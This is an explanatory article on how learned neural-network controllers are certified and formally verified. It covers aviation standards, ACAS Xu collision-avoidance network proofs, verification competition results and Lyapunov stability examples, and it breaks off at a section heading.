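# Learned controllers: formal guarantees, known failure modes, and what regulators and operators ask for

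## What a learned controller is and two ways to vouch for it

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into actions on that system. A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches a boiler on or off. An autopilot reads altitude, speed and attitude and moves the control surfaces. The controller and the system form a closed loop, in which each action changes the system's state and the next action depends on a measurement of that new state. Errors also carry over from one step to the next, so a controller whose individual actions look sensible can still drive the system into a bad state over a hundred steps.

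For most of the history of control engineering, engineers wrote the rule that a controller follows. A learned controller gets its rule from training, in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers, usually the weights of a neural network, until the outputs score well against data or in a simulator. Engineers have built learned controllers, or networks that advise a human at the controls, for aircraft, cars, insulin dosing, fusion experiments and chemical plants.

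People who must approve a learned controller, or work beside one, want reasons to rely on it. One is a formal guarantee, which is a mathematical proof that the system never does certain things, given stated assumptions. Another is documented failure behaviour, which is a tested record of how the system stops doing its job, how anyone would notice, and what takes over. The two cover different events, so it is mostly wrong to rank proof above the failure record. A controller with two neurons is enough to show this.

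### Training, and what happens after it

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers, with each layer feeding the next. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, which are numbers found during training, adds up the products (usually with a constant) and applies an activation function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

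AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a joint report on certification by aircraft makers, avionics suppliers, NASA and the US regulator, describes the main ways to train a network. In supervised learning, every training example includes the right answer, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between the network's output and that answer. For a controller, the answers might be a skilled pilot's commands or the output of an older, slower algorithm. Reinforcement learning works without supplied answers. The controller, called a policy here, acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a numerical reward after its actions. Training shifts the weights towards actions that bring more reward. In AVSI's example, an autopilot receives a positive reward for steady, level flight at cruise altitude and a negative one for straying from it.

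The difference matters to an auditor because supervised training leaves a dataset that someone can inspect, while reinforcement learning leaves a simulator, a reward formula and the situations the policy happened to encounter. If the designers chose the reward badly, a policy can score very well and still do harm. AVSI lists this kind of mistake among its machine-learning failure modes.

Training can also end before a system enters service or continue afterwards. The 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights stay fixed in operation, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. Nobody can qualify every version of a system that keeps changing, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process, which the FAA treats as a research topic. AVSI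 had reached much the same view four years earlier. It worried that an airline could lose track of which version was flying, and that crews trained on one behaviour could encounter another. It recommended collecting data in service, retraining on the ground, and recertifying the new frozen version before release.

Because a frozen network does not change, whatever someone proves or measures about it remains true, though the aircraft around it may change.

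### How ordinary control software gets approved

US airworthiness rules require that equipment "perform their intended functions under all foreseeable operating conditions". For large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out acceptable means of showing this and states that they are not the only ones. An applicant may therefore propose another means, as is needed for learned systems.

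In the usual approach, engineers list the aircraft's functions, work out what would happen if each one failed, and sort the outcomes into five classes by severity. The class sets the assurance level, which is the degree of rigour required of the developers. For software, this means meeting objectives in DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators both accept. The counts below come from *DO-178C Guidance*, a page by Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools.

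| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 |

The big step is between C and D, which goes some way to explaining why the first applicants with neural networks aim for D.

Rapita Systems also gives tolerated failure rates for the upper levels: one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, one hazardous failure per ten million, and one major failure per hundred thousand. These figures apply to the function as a whole. AVSI points out that nobody calculates a failure probability for the software inside it. The whole scheme depends on the safety assessment's assumption that developers who meet the objectives for the right level have removed the design errors that matter.

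Developers first write requirements, starting from the aircraft and working down through the system to the individual piece of software, until the requirements are almost as specific as code. They then check that code implements every requirement and that every piece of code traces back to one. Next they run tests based on the requirements and measure how much of the code those tests run, which is called structural coverage. Code that the tests never run points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or a function that nobody wanted.

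Level A software has to meet a demanding form of this measure called modified condition/decision coverage. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains how a reviewer can check a developer's claim to have met it. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an alarm should sound when the aircraft is low and either the landing gear is up or the gear sensor has failed. In the first test, the aircraft is low, the gear is up and the sensor is healthy, so the alarm should sound. The second test changes only the height, and the third changes only the gear from the first test; the alarm should stay silent in both. The fourth keeps the aircraft low and the gear down but has the sensor fail, so the alarm should sound again. These four tests are enough, out of eight possible combinations,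 and the second would catch a programmer who typed "or" where the requirement had "and".

Engineers also carry out a failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list the ways each part of a system can fail, then work out the consequence of each failure and how anyone would detect it. AVSI describes the combined result as two claims: the software does what its requirements call for, and it does nothing else.

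### Why a network defeats the method

Tracing software to its requirements is the first thing to fail with a learned controller. In ordinary software, a comparison with 500 feet is there because a requirement mentions 500 feet, whereas a network's weight may be 0.3172 only because that was its value when training stopped. The FAA's roadmap describes a network as possibly thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic, with no path from any of them to a higher-level requirement. The training data are in a sense the real requirement, but AVSI rejects them as a substitute for a specification. Nothing guarantees that a dataset is complete, or even representative of what the network will encounter.

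Structural coverage also fails as a measure of how well a neural network has been tested. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025), Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, observe that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. The program that runs a network is a short loop of multiplying and adding. A good network differs from a bad one in the table of numbers the loop uses, and coverage doesn't measure those numbers.

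A tiny network makes the point. Let m be a measurement and let two neurons produce the action

u = −ReLU(m) + ReLU(−m),

which works out to u = −m. Test it with m = 0.5. One neuron receives 0.5 and passes it on, the other receives −0.5 and returns zero, so every line of code has run and both outcomes of the ReLU have occurred. The output is −0.5, as it should be. Now suppose training had left a weight of 3 on the second neuron, giving u = −ReLU(m) + 3·ReLU(−m). The same test runs the same code, achieves the same full coverage and returns the same correct −0.5. For negative measurements this second network pushes three times too hard.

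Failure analysis is also harder for a network. Engineers have long experience of valves that stick open or shut, but the FAA says a network's anomalous behaviour "may not be identified, or even identifiable". Redundancy also helps less than usual. Running three copies of a network on three computers protects against a broken computer, but AVSI's argument implies that all three copies share any error from training.

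AVSI repeats an old argument that testing alone can't deliver the confidence that safety-critical software needs. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a billion hours, developers would need about three billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years for one aircraft.

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, have had a joint committee on machine learning since 2019, and it is slowly developing a replacement for the lost evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first standard in mid-2026, covering only levels C and D because the members could not agree on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the standard as a draft with a target publication date of 31 December 2026, and gives June 2027 as the target for a separate analysis of the gaps that reinforcement learning creates.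 A level A policy trained by reinforcement learning is still far from having an agreed path to approval.

The FAA has worried that the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished network. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, its staff want applicants to write requirements about six characteristics of the trained model: its precision, its behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data. These are sensible requirements for a network that offers advice, but they cover only the network, and a controller's safety also depends on what it is connected to.

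### What a guarantee states and what a failure record states

A formal guarantee has three parts: a set of starting states, a model of how the system behaves, and a property. It establishes that the property holds from every state in the set, provided the system behaves as modelled. This is attractive because a set such as "all positions between −1 and 1" contains infinitely many states, and a proof covers all of them, including those no tester would have thought to try.

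*Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) separates proofs about a network alone from proofs about the whole loop. To verify a network alone, an analyst takes a set of inputs, computes the set of all outputs they can lead to (the reachable set) and checks that it contains nothing unsafe. Finding the exact set often takes too much computation, so the analyst computes a larger set that is certain to enclose it. If the larger set contains no unsafe outputs, the network is proved safe for those inputs. If it does contain some, the result is inconclusive, because they may lie outside the exact set. For the whole loop, the property concerns the physical state, so the analysis has to alternate between network and physics at each step. Even simple questions about a network alone are NP-complete, which in practice means that the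 effort can grow very rapidly with the size of the network.

A guarantee does not cover states outside its set, physical behavior that differs from its model, or properties that nobody specified. It also includes no estimate of how often its assumptions fail and no procedure for when they do.

Documented failure behaviour is a list of failure modes, each with its cause, likelihood, means of detection, effect and fallback. The entries come from failure analysis, tests in which engineers break things on purpose, and service records. The list leaves out any failure that nobody imagined or provoked. It also gives no assurance about cases that fall between the tested ones, where a network may behave oddly even when every component is working properly.

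AVSI's list of machine-learning failure modes includes distributional shift, meaning that the system does not recognise that its surroundings differ from those in training. The hazard is real, but this description is too general for a crew to use until someone specifies which change in surroundings is meant, what the crew would see, and what should then fly the aircraft.

Both kinds of evidence need a boundary, usually called the operational design domain, which is the declared set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. AVSI took the term from the car industry, where it covers geography, road types, speeds, weather and local law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses a similar idea in a 2026 paper to the UN's aviation body, which asks for evidence that a system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". A system and the network inside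 it can have different domains. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular language for writing down both, on the grounds that developers have had no further guidance on how to do it.

### One small system, worked both ways

Take a system with a single number for its state, x, which the controller should keep near zero. Left alone, it drifts away by 20% a step. With an action u it follows

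x_next = 1.2x + u.

The controller is the two-neuron network that outputs u = −m, where m is the measured state. It must always keep x between −1 and 1.

With a true measurement, m = x, and so x_next = 1.2x − x = 0.2x. Any state in the range moves to a fifth of its distance from zero, which is still in the range. The same reasoning applies at the next step and at all later ones, so the system never leaves. That is a complete formal guarantee for the closed loop, in two lines of algebra. (The faulty network, with its weight of 3, fails here at once: it sends a state of −1 to 1.8.)

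Real sensors have some error. If the measurement carries a bias b, so that m = x + b, then x_next = 0.2x − b. The first term is at most 0.2 in size, so the state stays in the range as long as b is at most 0.8 in size, even if the bias changes from step to step. This limit is tight. For example, a constant bias of 0.9 takes a state of zero to −0.9 and then to −1.08, which is outside the range.

This margin is generous, and there is also a wide margin for error in the growth factor. If the true growth factor is a, the next state with a perfect sensor is (a − 1)x, and the proof holds for any a between 0 and 2. At 2.1 the state grows by 10% a step, even though the network has not changed.

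If the sensor sticks at zero, the network receives m = 0 and outputs u = 0, so the state follows x_next = 1.2x. Starting from 0.1, the state reaches 0.89 after 12 steps and 1.07 after 13, which violates the requirement even though the theorem is still true.

A sensor stuck at zero has a bias equal in size to the state. For the first 11 steps that bias is below 0.8, so the conditions of the proof are met, and the proof correctly implies that the next state will be in range. The condition fails at step 12, and the state leaves the range at step 13. Someone who monitored only the assumptions of the proof would get one step of warning, and only if they had an independent way to measure the bias. A guarantee about the network alone, such as "for measurements between −1 and 1, the action stays between −1 and 1", would give no warning because it holds at every step of the accident.

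Here is the failure entry for the stuck sensor, alongside the proof. The second sensor is an addition to the design, because there is little to write under detection without one.

| | Proof | Failure entry |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Operation with a measurement bias of at most 0.8 | Sensor sticks at zero |
| Cause | None needed | Broken wire, seized sensor, or software that returns a default value |
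| Likelihood | No figure; the result holds whenever the assumptions do | From the sensor's service record; the equations supply nothing |
| Effect | State stays between −1 and 1 from any start in that range | State grows 20% a step; passes 1 at step 13 from 0.1, at step 4 from 0.5 |
| Detection | None | Compare with a second, accurate sensor; alarm when the two differ by more than 0.3 (step 7 from 0.1) |
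| Fallback | None | Feed the controller from the second sensor by step 12 at the latest; with no sound sensor, shut the process down |

Detection is harder than its row in the table suggests. Under perfect control, the sensor would also read zero and the controller would take no action, so the controller's own data can't reveal the fault. An alarm at 0.3 is usable only if two healthy sensors agree more closely than that, a much stricter hardware requirement than the 0.8 the proof tolerates. The fallback also has a deadline. AVSI similarly concluded that runtime monitors, simple components that watch a complex controller and take over from it, can keep a system safe if they detect and intercept bad behaviour quickly enough. In this system, the switch must happen within five steps of the alarm if the fault begins at 0.1. If it begins at 0.5, the alarm is immediate and the last chance to switch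 is at step 3.

The failure entry cannot replace the proof either. It covers only a sensor stuck at zero, so a sensor stuck at 0.4 needs its own analysis. Even a thousand such entries would not show that the healthy system stays in range from every starting state.

### The regulator's question and the operator's

A regulator decides in advance, for a whole fleet, whether anyone may use the system, for which purpose and in which conditions. A proof suits this decision well because it applies to every state in the declared set and an independent party can check it. An operator (a pilot, a nurse, a shift supervisor in a plant) works with the system after the regulator has approved it, and needs to know what to do when an alarm goes off at a given step.

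The regulator's and operator's concerns overlap. The FAA's rules require an applicant to show that a system performs its function and that any failures are "mitigated to an acceptable level", so the regulator's permission depends on part of the answer the operator needs. The roadmap also stresses that pilots need a solid understanding of their automation's modes, operation and malfunction.

Pilots sometimes describe the problem as one of opacity. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objecting to "black box" systems whose processing nobody can understand or track. The objection is fair for a network with thousands of weights. The two-neuron controller is small enough for anyone to read in full, but a pilot who understood it perfectly would still need the second sensor.

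## Proving properties of an aircraft collision avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones, and a set of small neural networks that imitate it has become the usual test case for proofs about learned controllers. Solvers can now check all the standard properties of these networks within minutes, but the results establish less about collision risk than one might hope.

### The table and the networks

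Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that alerts crews to other aircraft on a collision course. ACAS X is its intended successor, and ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, gives advice on horizontal turns. Its developers computed the advice in advance by solving an optimisation problem that balances the risk of collision against needless alerts, then stored it in a table for the aircraft to consult in flight. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. Those networks are a research prototype, and the deployed standard uses tables.

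*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes the version that most later work has used. This version consists of 45 networks, which together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five inputs about the drone and the other aircraft, called the intruder.

| Input | Meaning | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | Distance to the intruder | Feet |
| θ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the drone's heading | Radians |
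| ψ | Heading of the intruder relative to the drone's | Radians |
| v_own | Speed of the drone | Feet per second |
| v_int | Speed of the intruder | Feet per second |

Two further quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation (τ), determine which network to run. The previous advisory has five possible values, and the researchers reduced τ to nine values between 0 and 100 seconds.

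Each network has six hidden layers, with 300 ReLU neurons in total, and five outputs. Each output is the score for one possible advisory: clear of conflict (no change of course), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

Engineers had previously assessed the system with 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argue that this isn't enough for a network, which may have faults between the points tested.

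### Two properties

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that they thought the networks should have. Property 1 concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the drone. Clear of conflict should then have a low score:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1,145 and v_int ≤ 60, then y_COC ≤ 1,500.

Here y_COC is the score for clear of conflict. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the drone, in which case clear of conflict must not win:

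if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR).

The four scores on the right are for the weak and strong turns. Each property specifies a range for each input and a condition the outputs must meet.

### How a solver reaches a proof

A solver searches for an input that violates the property. It takes the network as a list of constraints, two for each neuron, which define the neuron's weighted sum, z, and its output, max(0, z). The engineer adds the input box and the negation of the property's conclusion. For property 3, the negation is that y_COC is no higher than any of the four turn scores. If some set of values satisfies every constraint, it includes an input that violates the property, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the network on that input. If no such set exists, the property holds throughout the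 box.

The network is hard to verify because max(0, z) bends at zero. The weighted sums alone would be easy, since standard linear programming methods handle very large systems of them.

A version of the previous section's two-neuron network, with one sign changed, is enough to follow the method:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

This is the absolute value of x. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let the property be y ≤ 1.5.

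The solver starts with bound propagation, which passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The property is true, but the bound of 2 is too loose to prove it because it allows both neurons to reach 1 together, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

The solver can then split one of the neurons into its two cases. If x ≥ 0, the second neuron outputs zero and y = x, which is at most 1. If x ≤ 0, the first neuron outputs zero and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Both cases exclude y > 1.5, which proves the property. If the property had been y ≤ 0.5, the solver would have found a counterexample such as x = 1.

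Tighter bounds can sometimes make splitting unnecessary. On this range, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. The best current solvers carry such linear bounds through the whole network and split a neuron only where the bounds are too loose, a method called branch and bound. Deep networks usually still need some splits, because the bounds get looser from layer to layer.

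Every split doubles the number of cases, so 300 unsettled neurons could in principle produce 2^300 of them, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz and colleagues show that this is a feature of the problem and no fault of one algorithm. They take a well-known hard puzzle, 3-SAT, in which one must find true or false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can test one condition:

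1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. Adding up these outputs gives a network that reaches a certain total only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and nobody has a method like that.

Most real queries are much easier than the worst case. Many neurons stay on one side of zero throughout a given input box and need no split, and each split tightens the bounds on the others. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about a tenth of the neurons tightened the bounds enough to show which side of zero all the rest were on.

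Their solver, Reluplex, also puts off splitting for as long as it can. It starts from a trial assignment that may break some of the max(0, z) relations, repairs the broken ones one at a time, and splits a neuron only after five repairs to it. They illustrate this on the same absolute-value network, asking for an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y between 0.5 and 1, and the solver arrives at x = 0.5 without any split. (They describe this network's output as always identical to its input. Their equations give |x|, so this is true only for inputs of zero or more, which are all the example uses. Even with two neurons it is easy to misstate what a network does.)

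### From days to minutes

The 2017 results are now history, but they show which questions were hard.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex result | Hours on the settled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: distant, slow intruder, so a low score for clear of conflict | 45 | Proved on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 |
| 2: same situation, clear of conflict never the worst choice | 36 | Proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
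| 3: intruder ahead and approaching | 42 | Proved on all | 8 |
| 4: intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone | 42 | Proved on all | 3 |
| 5, 6, 9, 10: one expected advisory in one region | 1 each | Proved | 89 |
| 7: large vertical separation, so no strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8: large vertical separation after "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 |

The total computing time was about ten days for networks of 300 neurons. On eight simpler test problems, with a limit of four hours each, Reluplex solved all eight, while the best general-purpose solver solved three.

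Katz and colleagues also tested robustness, meaning whether a small change to the input can change the winning advisory. This is close to one of the six characteristics that FAA staff want applicants to write requirements about. They proved robustness around individual inputs, and the safe size of the change varied by input. Proving it for all inputs at once requires two copies of the network side by side, and they did this only for small networks.

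The same group later built a successor called Marabou and extended properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 questions. An annual competition for neural network solvers regularly uses the networks in this form. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. In both years the best tools combined linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

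In 2026, three tools (α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck) answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions. They proved 139 properties and refuted 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The first 45 questions on the list all ended in proofs, and PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each. Hardware is much better than in 2017, so not all of the gain comes from the algorithms.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, gives an idea of how much splitting helps. It searches for counterexamples and propagates linear bounds but never splits, and it proved 54 of the 139 true properties.

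Tools can now verify properties of large networks, but size is a poor guide to difficulty. The number of neurons that remain unsettled over the input box matters more. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but settled only 38 of 60 properties for a set of much smaller image classifiers, from which the organisers had picked hard cases. It was also the only tool to settle all 50 questions in a newer set about the ACAS Xu networks.

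### A true theorem and an unavoidable collision

Property 3 correctly rules out choosing clear of conflict, and it holds for all 42 networks that Katz and colleagues tested, but it guarantees little. In its input box, the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. If the drone immediately begins a strong turn, at 3 degrees a second, it moves sideways by only about 22 feet before then. A near mid-air collision is usually defined as an approach to within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, so if the aircraft are already at the same height, no advisory that the networks can output will prevent one.

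Whether the drone avoids a collision depends on the advisories it received earlier in the encounter. Each advisory becomes the "previous advisory" for the next decision, so a different network may make that decision. A proof about one network and one box of inputs does not cover this sequence.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, point out that researchers had "verified" several properties of networks for ACAS X, but Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran still found trajectories that end in near mid-air collisions. Bak and Tran studied the early ACAS Xu prototype. Their method rounds the state to a grid, so it strictly analyses a close substitute for the real system. That is a fair reservation, but the result is still concerning.

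The reachability analysis described in the previous section can study the whole loop by working forwards from the permitted starting states. A backward analysis starts from the collision states and computes which earlier states might lead to them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. When there are disturbances such as wind, the backward analysis has to include states that might lead to a collision as well as those that must, because a safety proof has to exclude both. The method covers a fixed number of time steps, and precise versions scale badly with the number of state variables.

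### A proof without a time limit

VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, starts with a proof about a family of controllers and then checks that the network belongs to that family, so it doesn't need to follow the system through time. Their example is a car following another at distance p and closing the gap at speed v. With braking strength B, the car needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop closing. A cautious rule would let it brake at any time, but accelerate or coast only if it could still brake soon enough after the next control interval. Using a logic for systems that mix software decisions with continuous motion, an engineer can prove that a car whose controller obeys this rule never hits the car in front, however long the trip.

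An existing tool then converts the rule into a formula that relates each state to the actions allowed there. The remaining check involves only the network, whose output must never break the formula in a state from which braking would still avoid a crash. If the network passes, the safety proof applies to it too. As in the small example in the previous section, checking a single step is enough to cover all later ones.

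The formula contains v², whereas ordinary network solvers accept only linear constraints. The companion method, Mosaic, closes this gap in stages:

1. It encloses the curved constraints between straight ones. For closing speeds up to 100, for example, it might ask for the stopping distance from 100 whenever v is above 50, and the stopping distance from 50 otherwise. This is stricter than necessary, but linear.
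2. It cuts the input space into tiles, each with its own linear question, and passes these to an ordinary network solver.
3. Around any counterexample it finds the region in which the same neurons are on. Within that region the whole network reduces to one linear formula.
4. A second solver checks that formula against the original curved constraint and discards false alarms.

For networks built from ReLUs and similar piecewise linear units, Teuber and colleagues prove that the method finds every violation and reports no false ones. In the car example, one of their networks chose an unsafe action on about 3% of its inputs. After they retrained it twice with extra practice in the unsafe regions, the only remaining violations were at gaps below 0.08 on a scale that ran to 100, which an emergency brake could handle. The best rival tool they tried could guarantee safety for a tenth of a second,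 starting from 0.009% of the states.

The method was also applied to networks for the vertical version of ACAS X, which are different from the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They have six hidden layers of 45 neurons each and choose among nine advisories to climb, descend or refrain from either. The analysis covers every advisory except "clear of conflict" and assumes that the intruder flies level.

| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
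|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | None | 0.31 |
| Do not descend | Safe | None | 0.26 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,426 | 4.32 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,675 | 3.88 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 3.73 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,280 | 4.16 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.06 |
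| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.37 |

In one of the failures, the drone is climbing on an earlier advisory when the network switches to a descent of 1,500 feet per minute. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. The analysis counts only states from which escape is still possible, so a different advisory would have avoided it.

Each of the nearly 114,000 regions is a patch of inputs over which the network is linear, so the count depends partly on how finely the neurons divide the space. It does not measure how often aircraft would get into trouble. Finding the most likely failures requires stress testing, which a later section covers. The list of regions is complete within the stated assumptions. A designer could retrain on those regions, or have a fallback controller take over whenever the aircraft enters one. The two "safe" results are also limited in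 scope. When Teuber and colleagues let the intruder climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples.

### Who writes the specification

Property 2 failed on 35 of the 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that the failures were later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. If that advisory was to turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. This may well be harmless, but a property that people can waive after seeing the result is not much of a requirement, and an applicant could not waive a regulator's rule this way.

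The solver found that the network violated property 8 on an input where it disagreed with the original table. This confirmed a discrepancy already seen in simulation. In this case, the developers treated the table as the standard of correctness and planned to retrain the network.

Using the table as the full specification would require the network to match it everywhere, which would rule out improvements as well as errors. The table has entries only at grid points, and Katz and colleagues note that a network, being continuous, can sometimes outperform it. AVSI objects to using data as a specification because nobody can be sure a dataset is complete, but that objection has less force for a table that spans the whole range of inputs.

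The ten properties are not a complete specification. The box for property 3 covers about one part in 40 million of the full range of the five inputs. Volume is a crude measure, since encounters at close range matter more than most, but it gives a sense of how much the properties leave out. The requirement in VerSAILLE, that the aircraft never come too close, is much nearer to what a regulator wants, though somebody still has to write the model of how aircraft move and respond to advice.

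### Rounding errors and wrong answers

Most of the mathematics behind these proofs uses real numbers, which computers usually round. Reluplex needs millions of arithmetic steps for a large network, and exact arithmetic would make each step at least ten times slower, so Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers. The program measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They say these checks increase confidence but don't guarantee a correct answer.

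Rounding also makes it hard to judge a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that violated a property only within a small tolerance. As Ladner and colleagues explain, one tool could then prove the exact property while another found a violation of a slightly relaxed version, and both answers would count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, the input must lie exactly within the stated box. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result cannot count against another tool's proof. The verdict on a borderline case still depends on the software that runs the network. An aircraft's computer might round differently and, where two scores are almost equal, choose the other advisory.

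Solvers have ordinary bugs as well. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that the organisers marked wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, had one such answer. NeuralSAT had 94, and a newcomer with a late bug had 955. Vibecheck had none and came second overall, even though its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI programming agent write it in two months.

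Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists is much harder to check. The competition does not yet require tools to supply a proof that a separate program could verify. Ladner and colleagues name requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal, though for a regulator it seems more urgent than speed. Until then, agreement between independently written solvers is probably the best available substitute, and three of them agree on every ACAS Xu question.

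### Fitting the evidence to European rules

European certification work has a place for such proofs. In 2023, EASA and the avionics maker Collins Aerospace published a joint report on formal methods for "learning assurance", EASA's term for the extra evidence it expects about a trained model. Collins wants proofs to help demonstrate the absence of unintended functions, as structural coverage does for ordinary software. It also contributed networks to the competition that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 of the Collins properties, proving 45 and refuting 17.

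Under the German Aerospace Center's framework, a neural ACAS Xu would also need two declared domains, one for the system and one for the network. The network's domain is easy to define as distances up to 60,760 feet, all directions and headings, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The system's domain would have to cover situations that the five inputs leave out, such as a second intruder or a drone that responds late to advice. Ordinary code between the system and the network decides which of the 45 networks to run. There are networks for τ = 20 and τ = 40 seconds, but none of the ten properties covers the choice between them at τ = 30.

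## Proving that a neural controller keeps a pendulum or a quadrotor stable

Most of the properties that researchers proved for ACAS Xu concern the network alone, not the machine it steers. Proofs about the two together mostly use a few standard examples. One is the inverted pendulum, a rod balanced on its end that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Another is the quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. A third is spacecraft docking, in which a craft approaches its target under a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. For small systems, proofs can now cover large regions within minutes or hours. These proofs apply to equations that describe the machine, and in one recent experiment a real robot left a region even though its equations implied that it would stay inside.

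### An actuator with a limit

The small system from the first section, x_next = 1.2x + u, had no limit on the action u. Real motors have one. Suppose u must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and let the controller be

u = −clip(x, −0.5, 0.5),

where clip replaces a number outside the limits with the nearer limit and leaves any other number alone. Two ReLU neurons are enough for this, because clip(x, −0.5, 0.5) = ReLU(x + 0.5) − ReLU(x − 0.5) − 0.5.

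In a single run starting at 2, the state goes to 1.9, then 1.78, and is down to 0.07 after nine steps, which shows that the controller works from that start. To cover every start at once, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a formula V that gives each state a number. V equals zero at the target, is positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. The energy of a swinging pendulum with friction behaves much like this.

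For the small system, V = x² works as a Lyapunov function. When x is between −0.5 and 0.5, the next state is 0.2x, so V drops to 4% of its value. When x is above 0.5, the next state is 1.2x − 0.5, which is closer to zero than x as long as x is below 2.5. By symmetry, the same holds for negative x. V therefore falls whenever 0 < |x| < 2.5.

At 2.5 the hardest possible push only cancels the drift, since 1.2 × 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.5. From 2.6 the state goes to 2.62, then 2.644, and keeps growing. A better controller would not help, because this one already pushes as hard as the actuator allows. The region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system returns to its target, is exactly the range between −2.5 and 2.5. Here V covers the whole region, but in larger systems a Lyapunov function usually covers only part of it.

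The same limit exists in hardware. In *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller*, Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues (2025) worked with a small two-wheeled balancing robot whose motors accept at most 2 volts, and they note that no controller can stabilise it from every state. A stability claim for such a machine is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the starting states it covers.

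### Staying safe and staying together

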